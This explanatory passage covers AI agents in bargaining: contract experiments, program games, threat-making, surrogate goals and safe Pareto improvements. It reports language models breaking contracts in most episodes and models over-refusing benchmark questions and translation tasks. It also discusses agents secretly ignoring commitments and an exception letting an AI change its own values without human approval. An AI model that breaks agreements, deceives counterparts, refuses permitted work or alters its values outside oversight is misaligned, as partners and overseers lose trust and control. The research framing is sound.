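Suppose Blue needs one red chip. If each player supplies the chip for one of the other's moves, Red gives up one chip and saves one, so it still scores 70 and Blue gets the whole gain. The deal looks even-handed, but Red has no reason to sign it. On asymmetric boards, 49% of the contracts written in code gave both players the same number of squares. These contracts raised Blue's average score by 68% but did not significantly change Red's.

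A points contract can give Red a reason to help Blue. If Red covers one of Blue's moves in exchange for 10 points, Red ends up with 75 points and Blue with 65. Nash's rule would divide the gain equally, giving Red 105 and Blue 35, but Blue would have to transfer 40 points, and the limit is 20.

Points contracts also gave the stronger side more opportunity to use its advantage. Red gained 7.4 points on average from contracts in which it made a take-it-or-leave-it offer. When GPT-4.1 played Red, it secured promises of a net 12.9 points if the players could see each other's positions, and 5.1 if they could not. But Red could collect the promised points only if Blue reached the goal, and the players still had to arrange the moves to get Blue there.

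Delayed exchange was part of the difficulty. When players exchanged chips immediately instead of promising to hand them over later, both did better than they would have alone on 20% of asymmetric boards without a contract and on 26% with a points contract. Most models played each board only once per contract type, so small differences between the contracts may be due to chance.

### Vague terms, verification and enforcement

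In these experiments, the game enforced the contracts. Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, tested what language models do when nothing forces them to honor a contract. A supplier and a customer negotiated a catering contract, then carried it out over several weeks in which prices changed and food could spoil.

The models broke contracts with cooperative partners in 16–90% of episodes, even when the terms were easy to meet. Instructions or incentives to comply reduced this to 2.8–13.1%, but also reduced the models' profits. The less often violations are punished, the larger the penalty must be to deter them. If breaking a contract brings an extra 20 and half of all violations go unpunished, the penalty must be above 40.

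Vague terms also caused trouble. When conditions were very unpredictable, only three of nine pairs of models negotiated contracts that benefited both sides. The models rarely added clauses for unexpected events unless told to. But *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) notes that covering every case can be impractical. Two agents with ten possible actions each, in a thousand possible situations, would need terms for 100,000 cases.

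Program games rely on transparency instead of a court, and transparency is hard to achieve in practice. DiGiovanni and Clifton point out that an agent has to show that the code it shared is the code that controls it. Sharing the code may also expose secrets that the agent wants to reveal only under certain conditions. They suggest putting copies of both agents in a sealed environment, where the copies can inspect each other but can report only what the commitment devices decide. If a copy tries to send out anything else, the system deletes everything inside.

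Even this may not be enough for neural networks, whose commitments may be hidden in millions of parameters. Developers might have to design their agents together to make them readable to each other.

### Binding oneself to an unfair deal

An agreement can be fully verified and enforced and still be very unequal. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose Alice's program defects 40% of the time if Bob's program always cooperates, and always defects otherwise. If Bob accepts this deal, he gets −1.8 on average and Alice gets −0.6. If he refuses, he gets −2. If Bob's program accepts exactly this deal and defects against any other program, neither player can gain by switching programs.

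DiGiovanni and Clifton's theorem covers this deal as well as the equal one, and many others in between. It shows which agreements the players could sustain but doesn't predict which one they will choose. If their devices aim at different deals, they may punish each other. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore say that agents will need to coordinate on a target deal or be flexible about which one they aim for.

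Commitment devices are just as useful for making threats. In the earlier example, a threatener demands 30 and can make the victim lose 100 while losing 10 itself. Suppose the threatener submits a program that punishes the victim unless the victim's program pays. The threat is now credible, and a victim that reads the program does better by paying 30 than by losing 100.

This threatening program has much the same form as Tennenholtz's copy-checker, since both reward one response and penalise every other. But the copy-checker's penalty is the mutual defection that would have happened anyway, while the threatening program's penalty leaves the victim worse off than if the two had never met.

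The theorem's individual rationality condition gives the victim little protection. It guarantees only what the victim could get while being punished, which here is −100, so a demand for 99 would also satisfy it.

The victim can likewise submit a program that never gives in to threats, but this deters only a threatener that reads the program before committing. If each side commits before reading the other's program, as in a commitment race, the threatener's program carries out the punishment and neither side can call it off.

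## Can threats be made less harmful without agreeing on what is fair?

A principal who cannot prevent every threat can still try to limit the damage when someone carries one out. One way is a safe Pareto improvement, a change to how agents bargain that leaves every party at least as well off as under their original strategies, whatever those were. In the main examples, the agents make the same demands as before and change only what happens when those demands clash, so they do not have to agree on a fair deal first.

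Caspar Oesterheld proposed an early version in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the name "surrogate goals" for it in 2017, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2022) developed a more general theory about people who let representatives play a game for them. The people trust their representatives but cannot put probabilities on how they will play. The people can still agree to change the instructions they give, for example by ruling out some actions or telling the representatives to value outcomes differently. The new instructions are a safe Pareto improvement if they guarantee everyone at least the payoff they would have had under the old ones.

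DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, use a broader definition. Let p be the parties' original strategies, f(p) the changed strategies, and Uᵢ the payoff of party i. The change f is a safe Pareto improvement if

Uᵢ(f(p)) ≥ Uᵢ(p)

for every party and every possible p, and at least one party does strictly better for some p.

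### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal is an extra goal that a principal gives an agent so that others aim their threats at something the principal does not care about. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) imagine that Alice wants Bob to leave a local market and threatens to spend $100 on negative ads about his business. Bob could make his agent care as much about Alice burning $100 of her own money as about the ads. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead and be just as likely to get her way. If the agent refuses and she carries out the threat, Bob loses nothing.

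Suppose a threatener demands an asset worth 80 to each side. Carrying out the threat would harm the threatener by 100 and the target by 300. The target's agent yields 70% of the time, and the threatener carries out the threat after every refusal.

| Threat | Target's expected loss | Threatener's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Harm the target | 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 300 = 146 | 0.7 × 80 − 0.3 × 100 = 26 |
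| Burn 100 | 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 0 = 56 | 0.7 × 80 − 0.3 × 100 = 26 |

The surrogate goal cuts the target's expected loss by 90 and costs the threatener nothing. But the threatener has no reason to prefer the threat to burn money, since both threats bring in 26. The target can have its agent respond to a threat to burn 99 as it would to a harmful threat that costs 100, which raises the threatener's average gain from threatening to burn money to 26.3.

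Alternatively, the agent could yield slightly less often to harmful threats. If it yields 69% of the time, a harmful threat earns the threatener only 24.2. But Oesterheld and colleagues point out that some threateners may not notice the surrogate goal. Against them, the target's expected loss rises from 146 to about 148.

The threatener also has to believe the agent cares about the burned money. A threatener who thinks the agent will yield to a threat to burn money only half the time expects to lose 10 by making it, and will threaten real harm instead. This doubt is reasonable, because the principal would be better off if the agent secretly ignored such threats.

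A target could also try to buy the threatener off. Any payment between 26 and 146 would leave both sides better off than the harmful threat, but the target would need to estimate that range. A surrogate goal doesn't require this estimate. Unlike a policy of never giving in, it also doesn't make the threatener worse off, so the threatener has less reason to resist it.

### Simulated conflict

Two parties who would otherwise fight can agree to accept the result of a simulated fight. In Fearon's example of an evenly matched war over $100, fighting is worth $30 to each side. If they toss a coin for the $100 instead, each gets $50 on average.

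The parties use the coin only if bargaining fails, and they have to bargain as if failure still meant war. Otherwise, a party that would have accepted $35 to avoid war might hold out for $50. *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, Center on Long-Term Risk, 2026) describes the general idea as reducing the harm from conflict while bargaining as though the harm were unchanged. Historical precedents include single combat, in which two champions fight in place of their armies.

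A simulation works only if both sides accept the odds and have some assurance that the loser will honour the result. When the parties cannot arrange that, they may still be able to rule out the worst kind of fight. In one of DiGiovanni's examples, two AIs negotiate over the values of a successor. One demands a 50% share, and the other demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if refused. They could keep these demands but agree that, if talks fail, both will try to seize control without using such a device. Both prefer the resulting conflict to the original outcome.

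### An unfair split stays unfair

None of this makes the deal itself fairer. In the example of the asset worth 80, the target still hands it over seven times in ten, and the threatener still gains 26 on average from making a threat. A simulated war also favours the stronger side, because a country that would win a real war nine times in ten gets the territory just as often in the simulation.

DiGiovanni sees an advantage in leaving the parties' bargaining power unchanged. Raising one side's demands could cause more conflicts, and lowering them could make that side easier to exploit. The stronger party can also accept the scheme without giving anything up. But a victim of extortion who wants to keep the asset needs some other protection.

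A badly designed surrogate goal could make threats more common. Suppose a threatener could threaten to spread false rumours, which would cost 100 to do and another 90 in expected legal damages. Making this threat would lose the threatener 1 on average, so a rational threatener would not make it. But if the target's agent responds in the same way to a threat to burn 100, the threatener can gain 26 on average by making that threat instead. The amount burned therefore has to match everything the threatener would lose by carrying out the harmful threat, including through legal risks and damage to their reputation.

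### Giving a language model a surrogate goal

Oesterheld and colleagues ran what they believe is the first experiment on surrogate goals in language models. They used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios, which they then filtered and corrected by hand. In one, a fraudulent company presses a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its business directory. Each scenario came with three alternative threats:

- An ordinary threat, such as spreading damaging rumours about the restaurant.
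- A surrogate threat, in which the threatener burns an equal amount of its own money.
- A pointless threat, such as spending $100 on baking pineapple pizzas.

A model with a working surrogate goal should yield to the surrogate threat exactly as often as it originally yielded to the ordinary one. It should still ignore pointless threats. The researchers compared four methods:

- **Simple prompt.** The instructions explain surrogate goals and tell the model to adopt one.
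- **Fine-tuning.** The researchers train the model on examples of the desired responses.
- **Three steps.** A program first asks the model whether the text contains a surrogate threat. If it does, the program asks for a translation into an ordinary threat, and then asks for a response to the translation.
- **Three steps with a trained translator.** This works the same way, but uses a model fine-tuned for the translation step.

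The program uses a technique called scaffolding, with a separate conversation for each of the three steps. In the last step, the program shows the model only an ordinary threat. If the model could see that the threatener would only burn money, it might refuse more often because its user had nothing to lose.

The models, from 2023 and 2024, included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. In early trials, some never gave in to any threat. A surrogate goal is trivial to implement in such models, because they only have to keep refusing. Other models gave in to pointless threats as often as to ordinary ones. The researchers suggest that training texts rarely contain truly pointless threats, so models learn to respond as if a threatener has some reason to expect the threat to work.

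To get more varied behaviour, the researchers told the models to always yield to highly effective threats and never yield to silly or empty ones. The experiments therefore test whether a model can treat two kinds of threat alike. They don't measure how often it would yield without these instructions.

### How well the methods worked

Oesterheld and colleagues collected 20 responses per scenario for each kind of threat. Let p₀ be the probability that a model yielded to the ordinary threat before the change, and p₁ the probability that it yielded to the surrogate threat afterwards. The score is the average of (p₁ − p₀)² over all scenarios, so lower is better. A score of 0.001 corresponds to a typical difference of about three percentage points.

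Two sets of 20 responses usually differ a little by chance, even if the true probabilities are equal. The researchers subtracted an estimate of this chance difference from the score, which can make the result slightly negative.

Fine-tuning was best at making the models respond similarly to the two kinds of threat, with the three-step method a close second. The simple prompt did far worse, and it also considerably changed the models' responses to ordinary threats, which the other two methods left almost unchanged.

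The comparison between the two best methods is less certain, because the researchers fine-tuned only GPT-3.5. Without fine-tuning, that model often refused to translate the threats, so the ordinary three-step method produced usable results for only 55 of the 101 scenarios. The three-step method also has a built-in advantage on this measure, because if the threat is detected and translated correctly, the model answers the same kind of question as before and its responses should match.

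GPT-3.5 did better after training on its own responses than on those of GPT-4, a stronger model, even though the researchers had selected GPT-4's responses to match how often GPT-3.5 yielded.

The researchers also checked for side effects. An agent that cares about burned money might, for instance, waste its user's resources campaigning against an art installation in which someone burns banknotes. They wrote 1,216 scenarios in which an agent could prevent money from burning but nobody was making a threat. The table shows roughly how much each method changed the probability that the model would step in:

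| Method | Change, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Three steps | At most 1–5, depending on the model |
| Simple prompt, with written reasoning | A little over 5 |
| Fine-tuning | About 9 |
| Simple prompt, without written reasoning | More than 10 |

The three-step method also had little or no effect on tests of general knowledge, mathematics, programming and truthfulness. With the simple prompt, Claude 3 Opus did much worse on some of these tests, apparently because it refused more questions. GPT-4's scores did not fall, but it became much more likely to refuse to say whether it agreed with statements about its values and goals.

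Overall, the three-step method had the fewest side effects. The scenarios fixed the threat in advance, so these experiments tested only the target's half of the scheme and do not show whether a real threatener would trust the surrogate goal and choose the harmless threat.

In real disputes, a threat may also have no clear harmless equivalent. A target might respond to negative ads by running positive ones, but it has no obvious similar response when the threatener is burning money. A threat can also affect a third party that the surrogate threat would not affect. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest measuring how much other agents can extract with each kind of threat.

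### Why an agent might refuse

A safe Pareto improvement makes everyone at least as well off for any given set of strategies. But if the parties expect to use such an improvement, they may choose different strategies, which can cancel the benefit.

Consider the symmetric equilibrium of the earlier game in which two agents each demand 60 or 40 out of 100, and a clash costs each of them 100. Now suppose that the principals make clashes harmless, so that both get 0. The result depends on whether the agents bargain as before:

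| What a clash does | Chance that each agent demands 60 | Chance of a clash | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs each side 100 | 1 in 15 | 0.4% | 49.3 |
| Harmless, and the agents bargain as before | 1 in 15 | 0.4% | 49.8 |
| Harmless, and the agents adjust their demands | 1 in 5 | 4% | 48.0 |

If the agents adjust, both sides end up worse off than if clashes had stayed dangerous. Economists call this moral hazard, as when insured drivers take more risks. The principals could avoid it by telling their agents to treat a harmless clash as if it caused a loss of 100.

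An agent may also expect to gain by refusing the scheme, because others may concede more if they see the refusal as a sign that it is willing to fight. If it joins, counterparts outside the scheme may take this as a sign of weakness and demand more.

Finally, the parties may want different schemes. In a dispute over territory, one might propose a lottery based on the odds of winning a war, while the other proposes an even split if talks fail. Either would be better than fighting, but choosing between them is another bargaining problem. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the selection problem.

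A later post, summarised on the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page in 2026, discusses the same three obstacles (higher demands, signalling aggressiveness and the selection problem) and when agents can overcome each.

### When are an agent's demands really unchanged?

An agent will be reluctant to join a scheme if joining leads its counterpart to demand more. DiGiovanni distinguishes two conditions that could reassure the agent.

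Participation independence means that an agent makes the same demands whether or not its counterpart joins the scheme. Suppose Alice's agent demands 50 from counterparts outside the scheme and 60 from those inside. This difference violates the condition, and Bob, her counterpart, may stay out to avoid the higher demand. If Alice's agent demands 60 from everyone, it meets the condition.

Foreknowledge independence means that an agent makes the same demands it would have made if it had known beforehand that its counterpart would not join. Suppose Alice's agent demands 60 from everyone because it expects most of them to join, which would make a clash less harmful. If it had known that Bob would stay out, it would have demanded only 50, so it violates foreknowledge independence even though it meets the first condition. If Bob does stay out, the higher demand could cause a real conflict that would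 not have happened without the scheme. An agent that demands 50 in both cases meets both conditions.

Foreknowledge independence can be hard to achieve because the relevant decisions may come years before any negotiation. A company that plans to give its future agent a surrogate goal might start taking more risks now. By the time it builds the agent, it may already have committed to demands it would not otherwise have made.

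Timing could therefore matter. If an agent gets its surrogate goal before deciding what to demand, it has a reason to avoid provoking threats, because it cares about the money that others might burn. A principal that fixes the demands first and adds the surrogate goal later has less reason for restraint, since it no longer expects to suffer if someone carries out a threat.

Researchers have not settled whether foreknowledge independence is necessary. DiGiovanni finds the argument for participation independence clearer, because that property directly ensures that joining does not worsen a counterpart's bargaining position. But foreknowledge independence would protect against harm if other agents reject the scheme.

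### How renegotiation works

DiGiovanni and colleagues studied whether agents would choose such a scheme for themselves. They used the program games described earlier. In one example, two AI assistants arrange a meeting for their principals, which takes place only if both assistants choose the same time slot:

| Assistants' choices | First principal's payoff | Second principal's payoff |
|---|---|---|
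| Both choose Slot 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Both choose Slot 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Both choose Slot 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Different slots | 0 | 0 |

Each assistant might expect the other's program to give in to a firm demand. Both then submit programs that always insist on their own principal's favourite slot, and the meeting doesn't happen. Being able to read each other's code doesn't help, because the assistants have already committed to their programs.

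A renegotiation program adds a second stage:

1. It works out what the two original programs would do against each other.
2. If the result is efficient, it keeps it.
3. Otherwise, each program names a set of outcomes it would accept instead, all at least as good for both sides as the failure.
4. If the sets overlap, a shared rule picks an efficient outcome from the overlap. If they don't, the original result stands.

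If the other player's program doesn't renegotiate, the program acts as the original would have. Naming a set of outcomes instead of a single one makes the selection problem easier, because the programs' sets only need to overlap.

The two sides also have to use the same rule for picking from the overlap. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that the choice of rule need not cause another dispute. Each side can adjust its set to get the same result under a different rule, so neither has a reason to prefer one rule over another.

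### A limit on losses

DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, players have no reason to avoid programs that together guarantee everyone a minimum payoff. Each player's minimum is the lowest payoff it gets in any efficient outcome, and the pair of minimums is called the Pareto meet minimum. In the meeting game, the efficient outcomes are Slots 1 and 2, and each player's lowest payoff in them is 1. The players can therefore avoid the failure worth 0 to each, for instance by falling back to Slot 3.

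The proof takes a program that might leave someone with less than the minimum and adds outcomes to the set it would accept. These additions raise the other player's payoff only up to that player's minimum, so they don't reward the other player for holding out. Given its beliefs, each player expects to do at least as well with the additions as without them. If both players make such additions, each gets at least its minimum.

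A program can't simply add Slot 3 to its set in every case. Suppose player 2 would otherwise have agreed to a lottery with a two-thirds chance of Slot 1 and a one-third chance of no meeting. The lottery is worth 2 to player 1 and ⅔ to player 2. If player 1 also offered Slot 3, the shared rule might pick it, and player 1 would get only 1. So each program has to adjust its offer to the other player's program.

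In *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, Macé and colleagues illustrate the limit of the guarantee with two countries dividing territory worth 100. The countries can agree on any split or fight a war that costs each 50 on average. A country's worst efficient outcome is to give up the entire territory and get 0. The guarantee therefore rules out a result in which each loses 50, but not one in which both get 0 and the territory's value is wasted.

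A more generous fallback could encourage the countries to refuse deals. Suppose one country demands 80 and leaves the other 20. The second country does better by refusing if both would get 30 when talks fail, but it does better by accepting if both would get 0.

DiGiovanni and colleagues also prove that their assumptions cannot guarantee more than this minimum. If a country is almost certain that its rival will concede everything in the renegotiation, it has no reason to accept anything that would give its rival more than the minimum. If both countries are this certain, they get only the minimum, even if they keep renegotiating.

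### How much the proof assumes

The result does not require the players to predict each other correctly, but it does rely on several other assumptions:

- Each player commits without first seeing the other's commitment.
- The programs are binding, and each can read the other exactly.
- Everyone knows everyone's payoffs.
- Players are certain that others will not punish them for being willing to renegotiate.
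- A player that expects the same payoff either way prefers the program that accepts more outcomes.

The assumption about punishment has some justification. A renegotiation program treats a player outside the scheme exactly as the original program would, so that player has no direct reason to respond differently to it. A program can also withhold its fallback from anyone who demands more from renegotiators, which removes the benefit of demanding more.

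DiGiovanni's agenda contains two objections to this reasoning. First, an agent may check only whether its counterpart's program renegotiates, because it fears being exploited if it studies the program more closely. It might then demand more from every program that renegotiates. Second, the published procedure offers the minimum to any counterpart that uses this kind of program, however aggressively it renegotiates, so the counterpart has little to lose by pushing harder. DiGiovanni expects a conditional offer to solve this but has not confirmed it formally.

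Each agent also needs to check whether joining the scheme raised the other side's demands, which means verifying what the other side would have demanded without it. This may be harder than verifying a promise about what the other side will do. A surrogate goal might be easier to verify, because a counterpart could check that the principal gave the agent the new goal and then left the bargaining to it.

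In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) studied commitments that others can verify only after the fact. In some cases, they found efficient ways to decide whether a safe Pareto improvement exists, but they proved that the problem is computationally hard in others.

Oesterheld has also pointed out a gap in the original justification for these schemes. Showing that a surrogate goal is better than an agent's default strategy does not show that it is better than every alternative, such as the principal telling the agent to ignore threats altogether. DiGiovanni and colleagues try to close this gap by letting a player add renegotiation to whichever program it would otherwise have chosen.

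### Keeping the option open

DiGiovanni thinks that advanced AI agents will probably use safe Pareto improvements without special encouragement, but worries that earlier decisions could prevent this. For instance, a developer might forbid an AI from changing its values without human approval, as a precaution against misalignment. If a war between AIs then wiped out humanity, the AI could never get permission to adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot consult any humans. Developers would then have to trust the AI to judge when the exception applied.

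The agenda includes planned tests of whether language models make this kind of mistake. Some would check whether a model recommends a hasty commitment that rules out these schemes, including when a user asks for one. Others would check whether it investigates alternatives before a high-stakes decision if it has the time and tools. The researchers would also look for models that misunderstand the theory, overlook an obviously useful scheme or treat disputed questions as settled.

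The tests would start with ordinary chats and move on to negotiations in which language-model agents delegate to other agents. DiGiovanni wants to count only unambiguous mistakes, because a model may have good reasons to reject a scheme. *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) gives more detail about how to run the tests and what should count as a clear failure.

The agenda cites a preliminary example but reports no failure rates. DiGiovanni expects that clear failures may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes prompts, and is unsure how much we can learn about future models from today's. In the researchers' experience, current models reason poorly about safe Pareto improvements even when given a lot of background. The agenda therefore also proposes simple remedies, such as putting good explanations of safe Pareto improvements in a model's prompt or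 training data.
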